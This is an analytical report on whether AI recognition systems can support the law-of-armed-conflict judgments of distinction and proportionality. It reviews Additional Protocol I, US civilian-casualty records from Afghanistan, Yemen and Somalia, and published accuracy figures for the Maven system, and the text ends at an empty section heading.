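# Can machine perception support distinction and proportionality judgments under uncertainty?

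## What the law requires an attacker to know

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, regulates how states and armed groups may fight. Two of its duties, distinction and proportionality, govern whom and what they may attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Incidental harm, which US doctrine calls collateral damage, means civilian death, injury or damage from an attack aimed at a military target.

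Attackers rarely have all the knowledge these duties depend on. They work from camera images, radar tracks, intercepted calls and old files, often against an enemy who is hiding. Militaries now sort through much of this material with machine learning, software that learns patterns from large sets of examples. Some weapons can also fire at whatever matches a stored description. Whether such systems can support judgments of distinction and proportionality depends on what an attacker has to find out before attacking.

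### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the fullest written statement of the duties of distinction and proportionality in wars between states. Article 48, its basic rule, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives.

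Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. Military objectives are objects that "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first part by its nature. A bridge may meet it by its location, and a school only if fighters use it or intend to. Because the test depends on current circumstances, an object can gain or lose its status as a military objective while looking the same from above.

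People's status can change just as quickly. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories, such as organised militias. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so they lose protection when they take a direct part and regain it when they stop. Combatants can also gain protection, because Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight). This includes anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Article 41 covers people the attacker recognises as hors de combat and those who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such, so failing to notice a raised white flag does not automatically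 excuse an attacker.

Under Article 50, an attacker must presume that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house, school or place of worship, is not contributing to military action if there is doubt about whether it is. Neither article quantifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

The proportionality rule appears in Article 51(5)(b), among the examples of indiscriminate attacks, and again in Article 57. It concerns the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause and the advantage "anticipated", so lawfulness depends on a forecast rather than on how many people die. A strike can be unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody. It can also be lawful despite killing many civilians, if no reasonable commander with the information reasonably available at the time would have foreseen those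 deaths.

Article 57 sets out the feasible precautions that attackers must take to comply with these prohibitions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm, and must refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

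What an attacker must know depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* collects the declarations that states made on joining. Canada takes "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, in view of all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. The declarations on information differ in wording. Austria treats the information "actually available" to the commander as decisive, while Belgium refers to the relevant information then available that it was feasible for the commander to obtain. The difference would matter if a second drone was free to look at a target but nobody sent it.

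### Which states the rules bind

Andorra joined the Protocol in June 2025, bringing the number of parties to 175, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2025). Several military powers are not parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified, according to the list of parties in the department's *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949*. Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. When the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, the Protocol did not bind any of the three as a treaty.

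Customary law fills much of this gap. It consists of rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as legally binding, and it applies to states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The most cited inventory is a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for this body of law. Its chapter *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) concludes that state practice has made the ban on disproportionate attacks customary. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, pairs the treaty's rules on distinction, hors de combat, proportionality and precautions with numbered customary rules from the ICRC study. For the United States, the legal analysis in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, which concerns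 a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, describes the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) as widely recognised custom and the precautions in Article 57 as binding custom. Whether the doubt presumptions are customary is more contested.

Customary law also matters because Protocol I covers wars between states and leaves out most civil wars and campaigns against armed groups, where much modern air targeting takes place. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck find that the customary ban on disproportionate attacks applies in both kinds of conflict. In *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, Henckaerts marks the kind of conflict each rule covers and describes some other rules as only "arguably" applicable in non-international conflicts.

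### Six tasks inside one decision

The rules combine three kinds of task that call for different abilities. The perceptual task is to establish from sensor data what is there. The causal task is to predict what would happen if the attack went ahead, compared with what would happen if it did not. The evaluative task is to apply a standard or weigh one thing against another, and two careful people with the same facts can disagree about the result.

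| Task | Where it arises in Protocol I | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| What is this object or person? | Articles 48, 57(2)(a) | Perceptual |
| What is its legal status now? | Articles 41, 50, 51(3), 52 | Perceptual in part, with inference about conduct and intention; evaluative where a legal category has to fit the facts |
| Who and what else will the attack harm? | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a) | Perceptual (who is nearby), then causal (what the weapon will do) |
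| What advantage will the strike bring? | Articles 51(5)(b), 52(2), 57 | Causal |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | Articles 51(5)(b), 57 | Evaluative |
| Is the information good enough to act on? | Articles 50(1), 52(3), 57 | Evaluative, resting on an estimate of uncertainty |

Suppose a drone's camera shows a flatbed truck parked four metres from a six-storey apartment block at nine in the evening. A tarpaulin covers something long on the back, and two men stand beside the cab. The attacker suspects the object is a rocket launcher.

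Identification depends on shape, heat and size. The load might be launch rails or drainpipe, and the tarpaulin hides most of the details that would distinguish them. If it is a launcher, its legal status is almost settled, because a rocket launcher is military by nature. If the truck is instead an ordinary one that fighters used yesterday to carry rockets, its status depends on what they are using it for tonight or intend to use it for next, which no single image can show. The status of the two men is similarly hard to determine, since they could be members of an armed force, civilians paid to drive, or residents who came down to ask about the truck.

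To estimate the harm, the attacker needs to know how many people are in the block at that hour, which the camera cannot show through concrete. The attacker also needs to predict what a given warhead would do to the near wall and whether rockets under the tarpaulin would explode as well. To estimate the advantage, the attacker needs to predict how losing the launcher would affect the enemy. Destroying a loaded launcher might stop a salvo an hour later, whereas destroying an empty one that the enemy can replace by morning is worth much less. Advantage also matters to distinction, because under Article 52(2) an object whose destruction offers no definite advantage is not a military objective. States differ over how broadly to assess that advantage. In their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Australia and Belgium count the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, and Australia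 includes the security of its own attacking forces. On that reading, the truck's value may depend on the larger operation that the strike belongs to.

Suppose the estimates are three civilian deaths and one salvo prevented. Article 51(5)(b) gives no formula for weighing one against the other, so somebody has to judge whether three deaths would be excessive. The attacker must also decide whether the estimates are good enough to act on, or whether to keep the drone overhead for another twenty minutes. Waiting might reveal the load, and the truck might drive clear of the building, but it might also fire.

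An error in one task can invalidate the others. If the truck belongs to a plumber, there is no military advantage to weigh the deaths against, and the harm is not incidental to an attack on a military target. Even a precise forecast of blast damage would not justify that strike. The attacker's choices also change the answers. A smaller warhead lowers the expected harm but may be less likely to destroy the launcher.

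### Weapons that select targets and software that advises

Attackers use machines in this process in two legally distinct ways. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information or targets for people who decide.

A ship's close-in air-defence gun is an old example of an autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, its radar searches the sky, its computer compares the speed and course of each approaching object with preset criteria, and the gun fires at objects that match. A sailor can stop the gun but does not have to approve each shot. According to Bruun and colleagues, autonomous weapons work from target profiles that people programmed beforehand, and the surroundings partly trigger the use of force, so users will not necessarily know which targets the weapon will strike,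 or when and where. People have settled most of the six tasks for the gun in advance by assuming that anything so fast and on such a course is a missile, and that few civilians are in the way. These assumptions have to hold for every object that fits the profile.

The Maven Smart System is decision-support software that the US military uses for data fusion and targeting. Built by Palantir, it grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone video. The system combines imagery, other sensor data and intelligence records on shared maps, marks possible targets and helps staff move them towards a strike. People still choose the target and approve the attack, though what they know about the target may come largely through the software.

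The US joint targeting cycle, which Just Security sets out in six phases, shows where each kind of system enters:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targeting. Neither system has much of a role here, although the guidance shapes what people later program into a weapon or search for with software.
2. Staff develop targets and put them in order of priority. Confirming that a proposed target is a lawful military objective belongs in this phase, and so does most of Maven's work.
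3. Analysts work out which weapons or other capabilities suit each target. Software can suggest pairings and support estimates of civilian harm.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces. With decision support, a person accepts or rejects a target here. With an air-defence gun, the equivalent decision is to switch on automatic mode in a certain place for a certain time.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out. The gun does its searching, identifying and firing in this phase, so it selects the particular target after the commander's decision and not before.
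6. Staff assess the results, and software can help them compare images from before and after the strike.

This difference in timing underlies a dispute about distinction. Article 51(4) bans attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues mapped the views of lawyers and officials, some of whom think a class of targets, such as incoming missiles, can count as a specific objective. Others think an autonomous weapon needs one particular target. Software that recommends a named building to a commander does not raise the problem in the same way, since the commander can direct the attack at that building.

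### Supplying facts and making judgments

Bruun and colleagues conclude that existing law does not prohibit people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of the judgments the rules require. They base this on proposals at intergovernmental talks and a workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022. States appear to agree, and also seem to accept that such reliance has limits, but they disagree about where those limits lie and why.

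One argument for limits on autonomous functions is that Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide", which many of the experts read as meaning people. Another is that nobody can hold a machine accountable for a violation. A number of states and the ICRC add that terms like "excessive" and "direct part in hostilities" call for judgment in context that no set of technical indicators can replace. Several also appeal to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which the treaty text invokes in the Martens Clause. The United States and the United Kingdom read the law more permissively, as allowing heavy reliance on autonomous functions so long as the decisions reflect human agency and people stay accountable. In their view, a person may exercise the necessary judgment well before the weapon engages. Some lawyers go further and read Article 57 as prescribing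 an analysis that autonomous systems may one day complete as well as people do. Even on a permissive reading, programming a machine to compute proportionality requires someone to assign numerical weights to each civilian life and each military gain.

According to Bruun and colleagues, states also disagree about whether the present limits are technical or legal. Better sensors and models could remove technical limits, but not legal ones. It is an empirical question whether machines can supply the factual and causal inputs, meaning what the truck is, who is in the building and what the blast would do, and the answer may differ for each input. Whether a machine may judge that three deaths are too many is a question of law and ethics that even a flawless casualty forecast would not settle. A commander who keeps that judgment still depends on the forecast's accuracy.

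## What records of past strikes show about targeting errors

People made nearly all the targeting decisions on record, so their errors are the baseline for judging machines. Most of the evidence concerns American strikes because the United States publishes more about its errors than almost any other country. This evidence is more informative about the causes of errors than about their frequency.

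### Why strikes kill civilians

Much of the research on the causes of targeting errors goes back to Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. His team used a method from studies of friendly fire, reconstructing each incident from investigation reports, combat system data and press accounts to find its root causes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents from wars in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

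Records of past strikes separate incidental harm to civilians from misidentification, in which forces attack civilians they mistake for the enemy. Between 2006 and 2008, commanders in Afghanistan assumed the problem was incidental harm and tried to reduce it, but the number of incidents kept climbing. When analysts examined real cases, about half were misidentification. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard wrote for the military in 2010, found that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Lewis cites that finding in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for JCOA, the lessons-learned division of the US Joint Staff. He adds that weapon malfunctions are much rarer than either cause, but gives no percentage.

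The figure of one half refers to incidents in Afghanistan, not to deaths or to all 2,000 cases. Air strikes there killed more people per incident than other kinds of attack, so the share of deaths could be quite different. Reliable counts for Afghanistan begin only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

Many misidentifications were mistakes about people's intent and had little to do with recognising objects. According to JCOA, they often happened when troops fired in self-defence at people whose behaviour seemed threatening, such as a driver who failed to stop at a checkpoint or men digging beside a road the military used. In Iraq, shootings at checkpoints and around convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005.

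In other misidentifications, which Lewis and Ilachinski call misassociation, someone attaches correct information to the wrong person or place. In Iraq in 2003, a pilot linked a report about a threat to a location that held civilians and friendly troops, and attacked that location. Misassociation can also happen when analysts tracking a fighter's car lose it in traffic and follow a civilian's car instead. The figure of one half includes both misassociation and misread behaviour, although their remedies differ.

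Incidental harm often involves civilians the attackers did not see. In Mosul in March 2017, a US strike aimed at Islamic State snipers brought down a building where civilians were sheltering, and the United States eventually acknowledged killing 105 of them. People also walk into view while a crew is concentrating on its target. In Afghanistan, some second strikes hit rescuers because forces had not properly estimated the harm a repeat attack would do.

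Research on the later air war against Islamic State puts more weight on the intelligence commanders received. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the New York Times investigation of that war documented faulty intelligence and flawed procedures that repeatedly led to civilian deaths. Military Times (2022) reported that RAND researchers named conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the major causes of civilian deaths in the 2017 battle of Raqqa. Bad intelligence can produce either kind of error, so these findings do not fit neatly into Lewis's categories. They are also not wholly independent of his work, because he co-wrote RAND's congressionally ordered review, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, January 2022).

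Human performance also changes with circumstances and training. JCOA notes that US forces could identify Iraqi soldiers more easily in 2003 because Iraqi soldiers wore uniforms and generally stayed away from civilian areas. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, better guidance and training in Afghanistan from 2009 onwards reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year, with no apparent harm to missions or to the troops' own safety. CNA had helped design those changes, so it was partly evaluating its own advice. A machine that outperformed the troops in Afghanistan in 2008 might therefore do no better than the same army did in 2010.

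Longer observation does not guarantee fewer errors. Drone crews can watch a target on video for hours, yet Common Dreams (2013) reported Lewis's finding that drone strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 were about ten times as harmful to civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft. Drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different missions, so this difference in harm does not measure the value of the video itself.

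### Kunduz and Kabul

In October 2015, the crew of a US gunship over Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates they entered led to an open field. They searched the area for a building that matched the description they had received from the ground, and fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing at least 42 people.

The crew could see a large building with people around it clearly enough, but they matched the description to the wrong building, a hospital. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, so checking its coordinates against that list before firing could have exposed the mistake without a better camera.

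On 29 August 2021, US drones followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. Their operators were expecting a car bomb, and they read the driver's errands for an aid organisation as preparations for one. They watched a man load containers into the car, but the containers held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The failure was in inferring a person's status from his conduct.

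*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes both strikes to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous information to fit existing beliefs. Michael McNerney of RAND told Army Times (2022) that the Kabul errors were part of a pattern of lessons "identified but never learned". *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) notes the US Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video also played a role in Kabul. Sharper video might have revealed the children or made the containers easier to recognise, but operators who expected a bomb would still have had to revise their view of the driver.

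### The Yemen strikes of 2025

In August 2026, the Pentagon sent Congress its annual report on civilian casualties, covering 2025. In it, the Pentagon accepted that three US strikes in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 during a campaign against the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, according to the Associated Press' *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). The Pentagon used US intelligence, imagery and open sources to judge whether a strike had "more likely than not" harmed civilians.

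The Pentagon counted 80 people killed in the strike on the Ras Isa fuel port, 68 in the strike on a detention centre for migrants and five in the strike in the capital, Sanaa. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, had referred all three incidents to the military. Its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) ranks the port and detention centre tolls among the largest that the US government has ever accepted.

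DeCamp (2026) points out in *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year*, published on an anti-war news site, that the Pentagon did not explain why it had attacked these places. That makes it hard to assign the deaths to a cause. At Ras Isa, US forces seem to have hit what they aimed at. US Central Command said at the time that it wanted to cut off the Houthis' fuel and fuel revenue. Airwars reported that most of the dead were port staff. The open questions there are whether a port that supplies and funds an enemy is a military objective, and whether the expected deaths were excessive.

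The strike on the detention centre looks more like a failure of information. Amnesty International found no evidence of a military target there, and DeCamp notes that a Saudi air strike had hit the same facility in January 2022, killing 91 civilians by the Yemen Data Project's count. Anyone who checked could have learned that the site held detainees. The attackers may have checked and struck for another reason, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

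A strike in Sanaa hit the home of a sheikh who may have belonged to the Houthi movement. According to Airwars, it injured him and killed at least three of his children. Even if the attackers had correctly identified the man, they would still have needed to know who else was in the house.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

The most direct attempt to connect AI with civilian deaths is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept. It compares the two years before and the two years after US forces introduced Project Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the counts, and the last row here is calculated by dividing them.

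| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people.

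The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, which could partly be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. By a standard statistical test, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The first period therefore includes about fifteen months under the strict rules and nine under looser ones, while the second falls entirely under the looser rules. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the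 number of strikes and the harm from each.

Adjusting for the number of strikes would not solve the problem. Maven is meant to help find more targets and speed up attacks, so it may have led to some of the additional strikes, and holding strike numbers constant would leave the deaths from those strikes out of its estimated effect. Without the adjustment, any deaths from strikes that resulted from the looser rules would be counted against Maven, which would exaggerate its effect.

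To isolate Maven's effect, an analyst would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes under the same rules that did not. That information is classified. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the same figures cannot show that it increased harm. They also do not support Palantir's claim that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

The military may not always have the necessary records. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official later said Maven had helped identify targets for the strikes. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), an investigation with Airwars, identified a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as one of those killed. When later asked about the use of AI, Central Command said it "did not know".

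### Why the counts disagree

Official counts of civilian casualties are almost always lower than independent ones, sometimes by a factor of twenty or more. *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022) gives the figures for 2019 from the time of the RAND review. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) compares the Pentagon's total for Yemen with that of the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor.

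| Campaign | US official count | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, war against Islamic State | 1,417 killed | At least 8,300 killed (Airwars) |
| Deir Ezzor, Syria, part of that war | Fewer than 30 killed | At least 695 killed (Airwars) |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 casualties | 490 to 1,118 casualties (Tritten) |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 casualties | 559 casualties (Tritten) |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 killed | At least 238 killed (Turse) |

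Part of the difference comes from method. Airwars relies heavily on local reports of deaths, while the military gives more weight to its own intelligence and often doubts outside allegations. McNerney said RAND had found Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's flawed by comparison. Local reports can still be wrong about who carried out a strike or whether a dead man was a fighter.

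No single correction factor can reconcile the counts. In the same war, the United States has accepted about 3% of Airwars' minimum estimate for Deir Ezzor but more than a third of the casualties alleged in Mosul. Airwars' totals also depend on which strikes it includes. Its *US Forces in Somalia* estimates at least 91 deaths since 2007, counting only declared or likely US actions. The comparison around Maven's arrival has a minimum of 104 deaths in just four years because it includes strikes less firmly attributed to the United States.

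Some disputes are about whether the dead were civilians, and a more accurate body count would not settle them. In 2025, US forces killed more than 120 people in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Trump administration calls them "narcoterrorists", and the Pentagon counted no civilian deaths in that campaign. Turse treats all of them as civilians.

Official records are especially likely to miss misidentification, because the belief that led to a strike also shapes the first report on it. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon initially concluded that it had killed Islamic State militants preparing a bombing, according to The Express Tribune's *Study faults US military on civilian casualties*. Without an outside investigation, the strike, which killed ten civilians, might have stayed on record as a success. Incidental harm is easier for an attacker to admit, because the attacker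 can still claim that the target was valid. Misidentification may therefore cause a larger share of errors than the records show.

A 2020 study found that most civilian casualty incidents since September 2001 had not been investigated, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. In early 2020, US Africa Command still maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child it killed near El Buur in April 2018. Yet its internal documents for the first half of 2019 alone listed seven reports of American and allied attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to The Intercept (2020).

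An investigation may find no error even when a strike kills civilians. The Pentagon's inquiry into the El Buur strike acknowledged the two civilian deaths but found that the forces had followed standard procedures, according to The Intercept (2023), which published the document. The procedures or the information the forces used may need to change, but an inquiry that only checks compliance will not show what to change.

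The record of strikes in Somalia is becoming less complete. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, while it carried out a record number of strikes.

The missing denominators also make it hard to compare people with machines. Lewis and Ilachinski measure risk by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes, and they warn that the result also depends on terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. Definitions also affect the rate. In Yemen, Airwars documented at least 30 incidents in which civilians died, in a campaign of more than 1,000 strikes, or about three incidents per hundred strikes. This rate is not directly comparable with the one in five for Somalia, because the Yemen total counts individual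 strikes, several of which can make up one incident, while the Somalia total counts attacks that Airwars attributed to US forces.

Even a perfect strike log would omit most identification decisions. Suppose operators examine 1,000 civilians, wrongly classify ten as fighters and attack them. Their false positive rate is 1%. If they also attack 90 real fighters, 10% of the people they attack are civilians. A strike log can show at most the second figure, because it omits the 990 civilians the operators correctly left alone. Tests of recognition software usually measure its performance on everything it examines, so comparing its error rate with the share of strikes that went wrong would make the software look better than it is.

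### What better perception could change

Misassociation is probably the most promising error for AI to address. Software could warn operators that the car they are following is not the one they started with, a use that Lewis and Ilachinski list among their priorities for AI. Checking coordinates against a list of protected sites could catch an error like the one at Kunduz, if the list is complete and the aircraft has it.

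Better perception could also help when civilians are visible but go unnoticed. Lewis and Ilachinski propose alerts for people entering the target area and for changes since staff estimated the likely harm, such as additional vehicles outside a building. They say only that such tools could possibly have averted the Afghan incident they examined. In Mosul, a camera would not have shown the people sheltering inside the building, so better software could not have detected them in the video.

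Machine perception would probably help only partly when operators misread behaviour. JCOA recommends long-range optics that help troops tell a long-handled tool from a rifle, and recognition software could help in a similar way. But a man correctly identified as holding a shovel could still be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. In Kabul, correctly labelled water containers might have weakened the case against the driver, but the operators would still have had to interpret his journey.

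Better sensors would do little to prevent errors caused by unchecked false intelligence, outdated records, as suspected in the Minab school strike, or missile malfunctions. They also would not tighten permissive rules. At Ras Isa, software might have counted the port workers more accurately, but commanders would still have had to decide whether the port was a lawful target and how many deaths would be excessive.

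A system that makes fewer errors per strike can still increase total harm if it finds many more targets. In Somalia, with 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the minimum toll at 25.

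## How well machines recognise objects and people in sensor data

Recognition software turns sensor data into labels such as "truck" or "person" in several steps. Published tests cover different steps under different conditions, so similar software can score above 90% in one test and below 30% in another.

### From sensor to label

In the earlier example of the truck under a tarpaulin, the sensor is the drone's camera, which turns light into an image. A detector searches the image for possible objects of interest and draws a box around each one. A classifier then assigns the contents of each box to one of the categories it learned in training, perhaps "truck". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes detection and classification as the two stages of target recognition in radar images, though many newer programs do both at once. According to Airwars' *Anatomy Of An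 AI Kill Chain*, militaries widely use convolutional neural networks for this work. These networks learn visual patterns from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

The software gives each label a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Users set a threshold, and the software hides labels that score below it. Labels that score 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

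In video, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames so that the truck keeps one identity as it moves. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) explains that detection alone cannot follow individual vehicles. Cameras often record 30 frames a second, and analysing every frame takes time and computing power. Skipping frames saves both, but vehicles move further between images, which makes similar ones easier to confuse. If a tracker swaps the identities of two cars, it makes the kind of misassociation that has already caused mistaken strikes.

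Recognition is only one part of modern targeting software. Palantir's documentation lists computer-vision detection as one of six baseline capabilities of the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

### How researchers score recognition

Suppose a set of drone images shows 100 military vehicles among many civilian ones, and software flags the vehicles it classes as military. These invented counts show how the results change with the confidence threshold:

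| Threshold | Vehicles flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Military vehicles missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 90 | 135 | 10 | 40% | 90% |

Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are military, and recall is the share of military vehicles that the software flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a vehicle raises recall but also produces more false alarms, until most of the flagged vehicles are civilian.

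Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The three rows above would give about 66%. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision scores for all the classes in a test, such as tanks, trucks and people.

A detection normally counts as correct only if the software's box overlaps enough with a reference box, usually one that a person drew. Researchers measure the overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Some scores require an overlap of at least 50%, while stricter ones average results over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. A low score can therefore result from badly fitted boxes as well as missed objects.

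When each image contains one object, researchers usually report accuracy, the share of images that the software labels correctly. Accuracy can hide failures on rare classes. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances and the software labels all 10 as armoured trucks, it can still be 99% accurate. Labelling a T-62 tank as a T-72 also lowers accuracy as much as labelling a bus as a troop carrier, although only the second mistake could make a civilian vehicle look like a lawful target.

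### What the sensor can record

Neither software nor a human analyst can recover details that the sensor never recorded, even by enlarging the image. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide fills about 23 by 12 pixels. A person seen from above fills about two pixels.

The viewing angle determines which features are visible. From directly overhead, a camera records a vehicle's roof but not its wheels or tracks. From a low angle, walls and trees hide more of the street. Smoke blocks visible light. At night, a thermal camera can pick out warm engines and bodies, but a red cross painted on a roof may barely show if the paint is as warm as the surface around it. Partial cover can hide the features needed to identify an object, such as launch rails under a tarpaulin.

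Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes collected along a flight path. It works in any weather, day or night (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). It has other weaknesses, which *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with radar images of the same car in several places. Near a factory, the radar shadows of buildings and roadside trees could hide the car, and in woodland the trees added their own reflections.

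Combining sensors or looking again from another angle can recover some of the missing information. For the truck under the tarpaulin, moving the drone might help more than installing a better classifier.

### Maven's accuracy

Maven, a military recognition system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in February 2024 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

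These figures are hard to interpret because "correctly identified" could mean precision, recall or something else. Analysts would presumably also do worse in bad weather, but Livingstone gives no score for them in those conditions, so the 30% is not comparable with the 84%.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. When the Maven team first sent its algorithms to Somalia, special operators found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later found that the software could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles, even though more than half of its detections were wrong.

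By 2020, the Army was using Maven to nominate targets in exercises. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in which the software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise tested the workflow on a single target, so it provides little evidence about error rates.

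The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. Its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's computer vision as highly accurate. The agency has also set formal criteria for evaluating models and accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

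The numbers that officials and reporters have publicised since 2024 mostly measure speed and volume:

- Maven's latency, the delay before it produces detections, improved by 80% in a year, an NGA official said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*.
- Twenty people using Maven matched or exceeded the performance of a targeting cell that had 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.
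- The Maven Smart System went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models, Manson told GZERO Media (2026).

None of these figures shows how many of the targets were what the software labelled them as.

### Recognition tests from 2025 and 2026

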